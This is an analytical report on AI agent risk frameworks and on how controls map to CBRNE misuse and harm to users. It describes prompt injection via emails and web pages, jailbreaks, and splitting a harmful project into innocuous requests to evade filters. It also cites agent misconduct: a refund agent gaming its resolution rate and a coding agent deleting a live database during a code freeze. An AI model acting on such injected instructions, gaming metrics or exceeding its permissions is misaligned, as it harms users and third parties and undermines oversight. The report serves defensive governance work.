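# Matching safeguards to the components and capabilities of AI agents: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive misuse, and harm to users

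## What is an AI agent made of, and how can it lead to serious harm?

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or booking a flight, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. The broader term "agentic system" covers any software in which one or more language models plan and act through tools. As companies deployed these systems in 2025 and 2026, governments, developers and researchers wrote frameworks for managing the risks. Many of these frameworks divide an agent into its components, identify how each could cause harm, and assign controls to it, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe.

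*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents one such scheme, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. It lists hazards, the harmful results of failure or misuse, and two of them have very little in common. In CBRNE misuse, someone uses an agent to further a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threat, and the victims are third parties. In harm to users, the agent injures the person it works for or costs them money, through false information or its own actions. The same way of dividing an agent into components may not suit both hazards.

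### One request, from start to finish

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an everyday example. A user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and file it in the employer's system. Partway through, the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent lacks the cap amount, so it pauses and requests permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The user agrees, and the agent reads the policy, changes its plan and continues.

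Underneath this is a short loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most agents run on some version of it:

1. The agent software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call ("open this file").
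3. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces its next output. The loop ends when that output is a message to the user and not another tool call.

A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents what has happened so far. Some agents also have long-term memory, which would let an expenses agent store the hotel cap and look it up after the next trip.

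Two features of the loop matter for safety. First, the model only produces text, and other software performs the action, so that software can block, pause or record the action before it happens. Second, whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like an order, the model has to recognise that it isn't one. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label only works if the model follows it.

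### Components and design choices

Khoo and colleagues count four components in a single agent: the model itself, plus the tools, instructions and memory that went into that prompt. Other sources divide the agent differently. Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, and counts the environment where the agent runs as a separate part. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself.

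Design choices concern how the whole system fits together, including how many agents it has. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes three simple patterns: agents that work one after another, a supervisor that calls on specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. Splitting the work has a safety benefit because each agent can have its own narrow set of tools and permissions. But agents that share context can pass sensitive data to a less secure agent, and an early mistake can grow as later agents act on it. For example, one agent might make up an inventory figure and another might order goods based on it. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published joint guidance on adopting agentic systems. According to Reed Smith's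 summary, the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, inputs, tools, permissions and memory, so a reviewer has more parts to check.

Permissions are another design choice. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and it prefers limits enforced by software to limits stated only in the prompt. Its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in the prompt. The remaining design choice is logging. People need a record of what the agent did to investigate an incident or notice a pattern of abuse, although logging does not prevent harm by itself.

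### What an agent may do, and how much it decides alone

Two agents with identical components can carry very different risks, and IMDA uses two scales to describe the difference. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how involved people are.

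An agent's action-space and autonomy vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent. One version can read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything or reach outside systems, so it has a small action-space and fairly high autonomy. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves every step, so it has a large action-space and low autonomy. A version that browses, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own calls for the most care. Human involvement also varies by degree. A person may review every action, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or look at the records afterwards.

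The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from authority. In its comparison, a robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy but hardly any authority, since it can do little except clean the floor. A digital personal assistant, by contrast, may read sensitive data on several platforms and act in its owner's name, so it requires much more scrutiny.

A more capable model does not automatically rank higher on either scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise with its abilities. In practice, there is some tendency for autonomy to increase. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that its coding agent Claude Code was working alone for longer. Anthropic also acknowledges that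 users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, which gives an agent more autonomy in practice than it formally has.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In the ARC Framework, a capability is an action that the system can carry out by itself, such as running code or making a payment. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* adds that a capability exists only if the system has both the tool and the permission, so an agent with search software but no network connection has no capability to search. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability from what an organisation authorises it to do. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, also treats the distinction between capability and permission as established.

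AI developers and government institutes also use "capability" to mean the knowledge and skill to give a person real help towards severe harm. This lies mainly in the model, and a clearer name for it is "dangerous capability". Developers estimate it by testing models on relevant tasks, and it can be high even in an agent with almost no permissions.

A hypothetical example from Khoo and colleagues shows why confusing the two meanings of "capability" is a problem. Their "Researcher" agent clarifies a question, plans, searches the web and writes a report. It has three capabilities in the ARC sense, while a second hypothetical agent, which builds and deploys web applications, has seven. An organisation that chose safeguards by the number and power of an agent's actions would give Researcher lighter ones. That is sensible if the concern is a deleted database. But if the model inside Researcher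 has a high dangerous capability in biology, the danger lies in the text of the report, and tightening file or payment permissions would not reduce it. The relevant controls are training the model to refuse, classifiers (models that label inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not) and restrictions on who can use the system.

An agent can also have a large action-space but a low risk of biological misuse. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an early agent that could operate a web browser much as a person does, which gave it a very large action-space. It succeeded 1% of the time on tests of whether it could help automate biological laboratory or design work, and OpenAI rated its risk in that category "Low". The pressing controls for that product were the ones on purchases and emails. However, OpenAI attributed part of the poor result to the agent's trouble reading text from screenshots,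 so the score reflects the model together with its interface and is weak evidence about the same model with other tools.

### Three routes to harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the website or the model is at fault. Anthropic divides risks in nearly the same way, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

A user with bad intent asks the agent for help with something harmful. If the model refuses, the user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards (here, controls against deliberate misuse) should prevent. CBRNE misuse mainly happens this way.

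An outsider can also hijack an agent whose user has done nothing wrong, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent searching the inbox to forward recent messages to a stranger. An attacker who takes control can use whatever tools the agent has, so the agent's action-space limits how much harm the attacker can do to the user.

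An agent can also cause harm by making a mistake. OpenAI tested Operator without its protective measures on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The sample was small and OpenAI chose the tasks itself, but the medication reminder shows how an ordinary mistake can affect someone's health. Coding agents have made larger mistakes. GovTech Singapore, for example, cites reports that Replit's assistant wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

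Frameworks that start from the ways an agent can fail cover hijacking and error well but can miss malicious intent. IMDA lists five kinds of bad outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that this classification is based on the consequences of agent malfunction. But an agent that competently does what a malicious user asks has not malfunctioned, so a reviewer who looks only for malfunctions will miss CBRNE misuse.

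### Who can act on each route

Several parties supply a working agent, and each controls different parts of it. The model developer trains the model and often runs it. The agent builder writes the loop and the instructions and selects the tools. The deploying organisation decides what the agent is for, which data it may reach and when a person must approve. The tool supplier runs the service at the other end of the call. In its system card for the later o3 Operator, OpenAI matched its own measures to the routes, with rate limits against large-scale abuse, a monitor that pauses the agent when the screen looks suspicious, and confirmations against mistakes. The same exercise works for all four parties:

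| Who | User with bad intent | Hijack by an outsider | Error by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model to refuse; acts against abusive accounts | Trains the model to recognise injected instructions | Trains the model to stop and ask when unsure |
| Agent builder | Blocks sites and tools that serve prohibited ends | Monitors what the agent reads; isolates it from other systems | Requires confirmation before purchases and messages |
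| Deploying organisation | Decides who has access; reviews the logs | Narrows the agent's data and permissions | Requires human approval of irreversible actions |
| Tool supplier | Checks the caller's identity and permissions | Issues credentials with a narrow scope | Rejects calls outside set limits |

The same control can be strong against one cause of harm and useless against another. A confirmation prompt helps against error because the person who reads it wants the right outcome, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse because a user with bad intent will just confirm.

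One person or company can also hold several of these roles. A firm that gives its staff an agent can restrict access and read the logs, but someone who sets up an agent to misuse it is builder, deployer and user at once, and can leave out every control that a builder or deployer would normally supply. Only the safeguards of the model developer and the tool suppliers remain, which is why work on CBRNE misuse focuses much more on the model than most corporate frameworks do.

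The model developer has the widest reach of the four. The World Economic Forum notes that many of an organisation's agents may share one model, so a single flaw in it can affect them all. But the developer does not decide what each customer connects the agent to, and Anthropic asks its customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. Tool suppliers also have a part, though a smaller one. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, but the sandbox does not cover outside tools that users connect. Bolin states that those tools must enforce their own guardrails.

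The frameworks use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after all of these controls. IMDA expects the deploying organisation to judge whether that risk is tolerable. This is reasonable for an expenses agent, where the organisation would bear most of the loss itself, but CBRNE misuse endangers outsiders who have no part in the decision.

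## How does a risk framework get from an agent's parts to a list of controls?

The ARC Framework turns a description of an agent into a list of controls through a fixed sequence of steps. A team writes down what the agent contains and what it can do, looks up the risks for each item, scores them, sets aside the minor ones and adopts the controls listed for the rest. Khoo and colleagues designed this procedure for organisations that run many agents, because they consider it unsustainable to assess each one separately in depth. In *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, an online guide published in July, before their December preprint, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) thank Singapore's digital ministry and Cyber Security Agency for their feedback. The ARC Framework is separate from IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework.

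### From 20 elements to 46 risks

The starting point is a list of 20 elements. Four are the components of a single agent, and three are design choices: architecture, roles and access controls, and monitoring. The other 13 are capabilities, which Khoo and colleagues sort into three groups:

- Cognitive (3): planning, delegating tasks to other agents, and choosing tools.
- Interaction (7): conversation, handling images and sound, official communications, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer through its screen and mouse, and using other programmatic interfaces, through which one piece of software calls another.
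- Operational (3): running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

An element becomes a risk when it can fail in a way that leads to harm. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three failure modes. In agent failure, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong objective. In external manipulation, a malicious person makes the agent depart from its intended behaviour. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, is inadequate or falls under an attacker's control. GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* illustrates agent failure with a customer service agent that refunds every complaint without checking any, to raise its "resolution rate".

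The possible harms fall into nine hazard categories. Four concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access. Five concern safety: illegal and CBRNE activities, discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, compromised user safety, and misrepresentation.

Combining 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards gives 540 possibilities, many of which make no sense. Instructions, for example, can't fail through a tool malfunction. Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to use their judgement, and suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. That keeps the list manageable, but it favours failures that have already happened over worse ones without precedent.

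The resulting list is the risk register. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* gives the totals as 46 risks and 88 controls, and the risks divide as follows:

| Source | Elements | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 4 | 11 | False information gets into the agent's memory |
| Design | 3 | 7 | One agent's mistake spreads to others |
| Capabilities | 13 | 28 | The agent makes a payment without authorisation |

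The 18 risks from components and design apply to every agent. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* calls these baseline risks, as opposed to the capability risks, which vary with what the agent can do.

### Why capabilities and not tools

Khoo and colleagues decided against writing controls for each tool, mainly because tools and actions don't match one to one. Several competing products let an agent search the web, so a list organised by product would repeat the same advice for each. A single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code, which have very different consequences. New connectors also appear so quickly that controls written for particular ones would soon be obsolete.

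They give two further reasons for looking at capabilities. Doing so lets an organisation scrutinise riskier systems more closely and leave simple ones alone. It also helps people without technical training, who can readily understand what might go wrong if an agent can make payments.

This reasoning works well for errors and prompt injection, where the harm depends on what the agent can do, but less well when two tools allow the same kind of action and contain very different knowledge. A connection to a weather service and a connection to specialised biological design software would both count as "other programmatic interfaces". The only risk the register lists for that capability is that the agent uses an unfamiliar interface incorrectly. It doesn't cover an agent that uses the biological software correctly for a malicious user.

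### Prompt injection, from source to controls

Khoo and colleagues use prompt injection through malicious websites to show how the steps connect. The source is the internet search capability and the failure mode is external manipulation. They assign it to all nine hazard categories, presumably because an attacker who controls an agent could use it for almost anything. In the register this is risk 34, and GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* recommends three controls for it:

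- Control 61 (level 0): use a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages. The service returns extracted text in a fixed format, so fewer hidden instructions reach the model.
- Control 62 (level 0): run a filter that detects injected instructions.
- Control 63 (level 1): prefer results from verified, high-quality sites.

The levels indicate how much freedom a team has in applying a control. A team must adopt level 0 controls as written, but may adapt level 1 controls to its circumstances. Level 2 controls are good practice, especially for high-risk systems. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* recommends a slightly more flexible "comply-or-explain" approach, in which a team can depart from a control if it justifies the decision.

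Some risk remains even with all three controls in place. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new kind of attack, and that two capabilities together can create a risk that neither creates alone. For instance, an agent that can both read web pages and send emails could follow an instruction injected into a page and email data to an attacker.

The preprint's main text lists slightly different controls for this risk. In place of the preference for high-quality sites it has "escape filtering", which neutralises suspicious text from a web page before that text enters the prompt. In the register, escape filtering is control 60 and belongs to risk 33, the leakage of payment credentials, where it makes little sense. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), a vendor's copy of the register, contains other pairs that also seem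 to be off by one:

| Risk | Control listed for it | Risk that the control seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 24: Undesirable content | 45: Decline requests for specialised advice | 25 |
| 25: Unqualified medical, financial or legal advice | 46: Decline requests for controversial content | 26 |
| 26: Controversial content | 47: Redact personal information | 27 |
| 33: Leaked payment credentials | 60: Escape filtering for web content | 34 |
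| 35: Unreliable websites | 64: Limit computer use to trusted resources | 36 |

LatticeFlow can't be the only source of the problem, because GovTech's own page lists the same three controls for risk 34. An older GovTech example puts the control of preferring high-quality sites under the risk of unreliable information, where it fits better.

These mismatches could affect real agents. Suppose the only risk that needs treatment in a health-information agent is unqualified advice. A developer who follows the register literally would install a filter for political topics and leave out the one for medical questions. Most people would notice the error, but software that looks up controls by number would select the wrong filter.

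### The two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to Researcher, which writes reports, and to Vibe Coder, their web application builder. Vibe Coder is meant for people who can't program, and it deploys its applications only to a test environment.

For each agent, a team collects the applicable risks and scores them from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It keeps a risk only if both scores reach the organisation's chosen thresholds. Researcher's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so the team keeps it. Vibe Coder belongs to a more cautious company, which uses 3 for both. One of its risks is that the agent deletes files or database tables. Khoo and colleagues give this an impact of 3, because the application never leaves the test environment, and a likelihood of 4, because tools such as Replit's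 have failed in this way.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Thresholds (impact, likelihood) | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Applicable risks, as reported | 38 | 48 |
| Applicable risks, counted from the register | 28 | 37 |
| Risks kept after filtering, as reported | 10 | 25 |
| Controls to adopt, as reported | 17 | No number given |

Some of the reported numbers can't be right. The preprint reports that 48 risks apply, but the register has only 46. Of the ten risks it lists as remaining for Researcher, two are numbered 53 and 54, which don't exist. Three others concern choosing tools, operating a computer and using programmatic interfaces, none of which Researcher can do. An appendix scores Researcher's risks in 28 rows and keeps nine, only three of which are among the ten in the main text. The reported number of controls does match the appendix, whose nine risks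 lead to exactly 17 controls in LatticeFlow's copy.

The most likely explanation is that the main text relies on an older, longer version of the register. According to the preprint, Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher and ten more risks overall. That implies 10 capability risks for Researcher, 20 for Vibe Coder and 28 baseline risks for both, whereas the current register has 18 baseline risks. Khoo and colleagues republished the paper in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. That version repeats the numbers but omits the appendices, so readers can't check them there. The mistake doesn't undermine the method, but the current register is the better source for the counts.

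### CBRNE misuse and harm to users in the register

Khoo and colleagues place CBRNE in the same hazard category as fraud, scams and smuggling. The term does not appear outside the hazard list, so none of the 46 risk statements or 88 control statements mentions it.

Some general controls could still help. Control 5 requires comparing several models before deployment, and LatticeFlow's guidance suggests checking whether they refuse unsafe requests. Control 38 requires adversarial tests. Control 7 requires logs of the model's inputs and outputs, which could help an investigator notice a pattern of abuse. Control 44 filters the agent's outputs, but its guidance mentions only hate speech, sexual or violent material and the promotion of self-harm, not scientific help with weapons.

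The most relevant control may be number 4, reviewing the model's system card, which is the developer's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. An organisation could learn from the card that the model has a high level of dangerous capability in biology. But this control is only level 2, so many teams can skip it.

Harm to users gets much more attention. The preprint's register doesn't state which hazard each risk leads to, so the assignments in this table are inferences from the descriptions:

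| | Illegal and CBRNE activities | Compromised user safety |
|---|---|---|
| GovTech's example | After a jailbreak, an agent explains how to make a controlled substance | A medical agent invents a drug interaction and tells a patient to stop essential medication |
| Main risks | Poorly aligned model; prompt injection | Unreliable model; unsafe plans; unqualified advice; made-up facts; unreliable websites |
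| Main controls | Model evaluation; logs; injection filters | Human approval; refusal of specialised advice; warnings about errors; links to sources |
| Does a control name the harm? | No | Yes, for medical, financial and legal advice |

Financial loss to users is harder to place, because the user safety category covers physical and psychological harm, and the register describes unauthorised transactions as a loss to the organisation. The controls still protect users. One requires explicit confirmation before every transaction, and another requires a second confirmation through a different channel, such as a text message, when a payment looks unusual. A third has a separate program execute payments, so that the agent never handles the credentials.

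GovTech Singapore's framework counts jailbreaking as external manipulation, so it covers a malicious user who tricks the agent into helping. If the user simply asks and the model agrees, a reviewer can classify this as agent failure, since the model should have refused.

The difficult case is a user who splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The agent answers every request as its builders intended, and its tools work properly. Every risk in the register needs a failure mode, but none of the failure modes describes this case well. Risk 22 comes closest, but it covers an agent, rather than a person, dividing up work to evade controls. The controls for Risk 22 are alerts for unusual behaviour, clear descriptions of tools, and checks on the format and encryption of messages between agents.

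The risk could be put in the register as manipulation, since the user has arguably manipulated the agent by deceiving it about the purpose of the requests, but that wouldn't provide a suitable control. The filters for manipulation screen for adversarial text, and these requests contain none. To detect the project, someone would have to examine many requests from the same user together, and the closest control in the register is the regular review of logs.

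A careful team might still think of this risk without the register. GovTech Singapore encourages developers to look beyond the register and imagine the worst that could happen if a capability "malfunctions or is misused".

### Rare catastrophes and the relevance filter

Suppose a team does add CBRNE misuse and scores it 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. At Researcher's thresholds, the team would discard the risk as too unlikely and would not have to adopt any controls for it.

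Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores mean, and Khoo and colleagues don't attach probabilities or amounts to them. As an illustration, let a likelihood of 4 mean a 50% chance per year and a likelihood of 1 mean 0.1%. Let an impact of 3 mean a loss of $100,000 and an impact of 5 mean $1 billion. The expected annual losses are then:

- Impact 3, likelihood 4 (kept): 50% × $100,000 = $50,000.
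- Impact 5, likelihood 1 (discarded): 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million.

The team would discard a risk with 20 times the expected loss of one that it keeps. The discarded outcome is 10,000 times as severe and 500 times less likely. A more severe outcome has the higher expected loss whenever the factor by which it is more severe exceeds the factor by which it is less likely.

The filter gives the right answer with other numbers. If the worst outcome cost $10 million, the discarded risk would have an expected loss of only $10,000. Many office agents are probably closer to this case, and for them the filter saves effort while discarding only small expected losses. The problem is at the top of the scale, where the bankruptcy of one company and an attack that kills thousands of people would both score 5.

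Multiplying the two scores helps only a little. GovTech does this in its older example, a fact-checking agent, where it keeps a risk if the product is above 9. That rule would keep a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, but not one with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. Multiplication does remove an inconsistency in Researcher's separate thresholds, which discard a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 (a product of 15) but keep one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 (a product of 12).

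The problem is worse for unprecedented events, because the way Khoo and colleagues estimate likelihood would give a new kind of catastrophe a low score until it happened. They give prompt injection a 5 partly because real cases have demonstrated it. In one row, they give the inability to audit failures a 2 because it is possible in theory but has not been demonstrated for a research agent.

CBRNE misuse might not even reach the impact threshold. In the appendix, Khoo and colleagues rate the impact of poor model alignment as 2 because a person checks Researcher's output. They also accept that people may use Researcher for unintended purposes, but rate the impact of this as 2 too, because only the user receives the output. Both judgements are reasonable if the user is the person at risk. But in CBRNE misuse, the person who checks the output is the one who wants to cause harm, and the victims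 never see it.

Khoo and colleagues can answer part of this criticism by pointing out that organisations choose their own thresholds. In the Researcher example, more caution would have added little work. With a likelihood threshold of 1 instead of 4, the team would keep 13 of the 28 rows instead of nine. A rule to keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely, would have added no work, because no row has an impact of 5. But the organisation has to realise that it needs such a rule, and neither worked example includes one.

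Teams have another chance to catch a catastrophic risk they discarded when they review residual risk. GovTech tells them to look for ways harm could occur despite the controls, and to add measures if the remaining risk is unacceptable. In the fact-checking example, though, the team identified three residual risks that all develop from risks that had passed the filter: sophisticated prompt injection, false information that spreads between agents, and unreliable sources. GovTech provides no template for the review, so each team decides whether to reconsider the risks it discarded.

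A more persuasive reply is that CBRNE misuse is mainly the model developer's responsibility. A company that deploys a research assistant usually can't test the model for dangerous capabilities, and it may be right that its own users are unlikely to make a serious attempt at misuse. But if 1,000 organisations use the same model and each has a 0.1% chance of such an attempt per year, the developer should expect about one attempt a year. So it makes sense for the developer to pay for safeguards that no single customer would buy.

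The register already depends on this division of labour, since control 1 tells organisations to use only models from trusted developers. Making the system card review mandatory would strengthen it, because an organisation can currently assume, without checking, that the developer has dealt with CBRNE misuse. The division also works less well when an organisation runs a downloaded model on its own servers, where the developer can't monitor how people use it.

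### ARCvisor and the lack of evaluation

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge in a comparison table that their framework has "no empirical evaluation yet". They state that a real example or academic study supports each risk, but this is evidence that the risks exist, not that the controls reduce them. They cite several agent safety benchmarks but don't use any to test the controls. In the 2026 proceedings version, they still describe validation as future work.

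They have, however, built a tool that makes the framework quicker to apply. Foo, Khoo and Lee, in *ARCvisor*, describe a web application that works as follows:

1. The user fills in a form about the agent or provides a link to its code, and a language model writes a description.
2. A language model selects the capabilities that seem to apply.
3. The tool looks up the matching risks in the register, and a more capable model scores each one for impact and likelihood and gives its reasons.
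4. The user sets the thresholds, and the tool lists the controls for every risk that exceeds them.
5. The user marks which controls are in place or planned, describes the residual risk and exports a report.

ARCvisor prompts the user to check and correct the models' work along the way, so that a person remains responsible for the assessment. But the tool draws its risks from the register, so if CBRNE misuse isn't listed there, the user has to think of it. Mismatched controls in the register would also carry over into every assessment. However, GovTech Singapore publishes the register as files that anyone can edit, and one correction there would fix all later assessments.

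Foo and colleagues ran a small pilot of ARCvisor in their own organisation. Staff from governance and engineering teams used it to assess real agents the organisation was considering, then answered a survey. On average, they rated its usability 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy 4.4. Everyone agreed that it took less than half as long as a manual assessment, although one person reported that it had missed a capability of his system.

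These results suggest that ARCvisor is convenient, but they provide little evidence about safety. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small but don't report its size. The survey also asked whether the tool had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks, but the answers can't show whether it missed risks nobody thought of. Most importantly, the pilot did not measure whether agents caused less harm after teams adopted the recommended controls. LatticeFlow has left space in its copy of the register for tests of whether an agent passes each control, but has not yet linked any.

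## How do other frameworks divide the same agent?

The ARC Framework ties most of its risks to what an agent can do. Other frameworks start from where the agent works, how much it decides on its own, how an attacker could compromise it, or the layers of software it runs on. The starting point largely determines which risks a reviewer notices, and most of these starting points make CBRNE misuse easy to overlook.

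### Context and autonomy

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records the 22 January launch of IMDA's framework, which guides organisations that build or buy agents. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it in June. The framework lists eight components. Four are also in the ARC Framework, and the others are planning and reasoning, protocols (standard formats for messages between agents and tools), controls, and logging and monitoring. IMDA added controls and logging in this version, so it now treats an agent without them as incomplete.

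The components show where something can go wrong. To judge how serious it would be, IMDA lists factors that affect impact and likelihood:

- Impact: how much error the use case tolerates, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether they can be reversed.
- Likelihood: autonomy, the complexity of the task, access to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the whole system.

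External systems appear in both lists because an agent can leak data to them and pick up injected instructions from them. The factors have no scores or cut-offs, so each organisation has to weigh them itself. None of the factors concerns who the user is or what the user wants, so a firm that offers an agent to anonymous members of the public could give the same answers as one that restricts it to vetted staff.

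Autonomy is much more central to the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* than it is for IMDA, which treats it as one factor among many. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the profile in February 2026, extending the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls everything, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and role-based permissions. The profile also divides risks into seven categories, including malicious misuse, loss of control, and problems in how people interact with agents.

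*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed levels are not enough for systems that keep changing. Its "dimensional governance" tracks how decision authority, process autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI, and calls for a response when a system approaches a threshold. This suits gradual changes that a fixed level would miss, such as staff no longer reading what they approve. But it is meant for policymakers and doesn't give engineers a catalogue of controls.

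Autonomy is a poor trigger for safeguards against CBRNE misuse, because a malicious user who approves every step keeps the agent at a low level of autonomy but could still get dangerous help. Greater autonomy may increase the risk, since the user needs less skill when the agent works alone. The Berkeley profile can still cover misuse at low autonomy because it lists malicious misuse separately.

### Threats and layers

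Security frameworks start from attacks. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It is for the people who build and defend agents and those who make decisions about them. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten threats, which fall roughly into three groups:

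- What the agent takes in: goal hijacking, compromised suppliers of tools or models, and poisoned memory or context.
- What the agent can do: misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution.
- How the agent relates to people and other agents: insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

Sotiropoulos (2026) gives an example of each in *Agentic Security*. For goal hijacking, he uses a variant of EchoLeak, a prompt injection by email that gets Microsoft's Copilot to send earlier messages and attachments to the attacker.

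Eight of Sotiropoulos's ten examples depend on an attacker. In one of the other two, cyber-defence agents shut down a network over a false alert, which an attacker may have planted. The other is the Replit database deletion. Sotiropoulos files it under rogue agents, which he defines as "compromised or malicious agents", but he mentions no attacker and attributes the deletion to a hallucinated maintenance task. The list has no obvious place for an error that involves no attacker and does not spread, which is a weakness when the concern is harm to users. In all ten examples, the damage falls on the people or organisations that use or run the agents.

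*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method for security engineers, AI researchers and developers. The original version has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, the agent ecosystem, and evaluation and observability (IriusRisk, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*). A reviewer looks for threats within each layer and across layers. For example, false records in the data layer could distort an agent's plan and then reach other agents in the ecosystem.

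The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten. *AI Agents* (2026), also from the Alliance, describes the underlying architecture, in which three layers cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; four cover agency, environment and execution; and three cover governance and accountability. Both versions of MAESTRO focus on the process inside the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) commends MAESTRO and the Berkeley profile for this, because checking only an agent's final output can miss how it revised its plan or chose its tools.

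### Which controls are hard to get around

A list of threats does not specify how to stop them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) argues more generally that standards and threat models define what to control, but the running system has to decide how the controls combine.

IMDA advises organisations to consider how a control works before they choose it. Its guidance distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those that depend on a model's judgement or on a prompt. For an agent that handles email, they could look like this:

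- Structural: the agent can save drafts but has no function for sending them.
- Rule-based: software rejects any recipient outside the company.
- Model-based: a classifier reads each draft and blocks confidential material.
- Prompt-layer: the agent's instructions tell it to write only to colleagues.

IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, especially for higher-risk actions, because structural and rule-based controls work the same way whatever the model decides, while prompts tend to differ between users. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define through fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model-based safeguard can work best. The Singapore framework's strongest controls are least suited to CBRNE misuse, which belongs in this exception because a fixed rule can't reliably separate a dangerous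 scientific question from a legitimate one.

Human approval is another control, and IMDA suggests four triggers for it: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. If the system can't reach the approver, it should deny the action.

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, turn such triggers into rules that software checks while the agent runs. Like Khoo and colleagues, they start from capabilities and produce a risk register, but they take their risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600. The steps are:

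1. List every tool and resource the agent uses as it plans, acts, observes and reflects.
2. Match each capability to risks in the repository, and add risks specific to agents.
3. Write a machine-readable policy for each category of risk.
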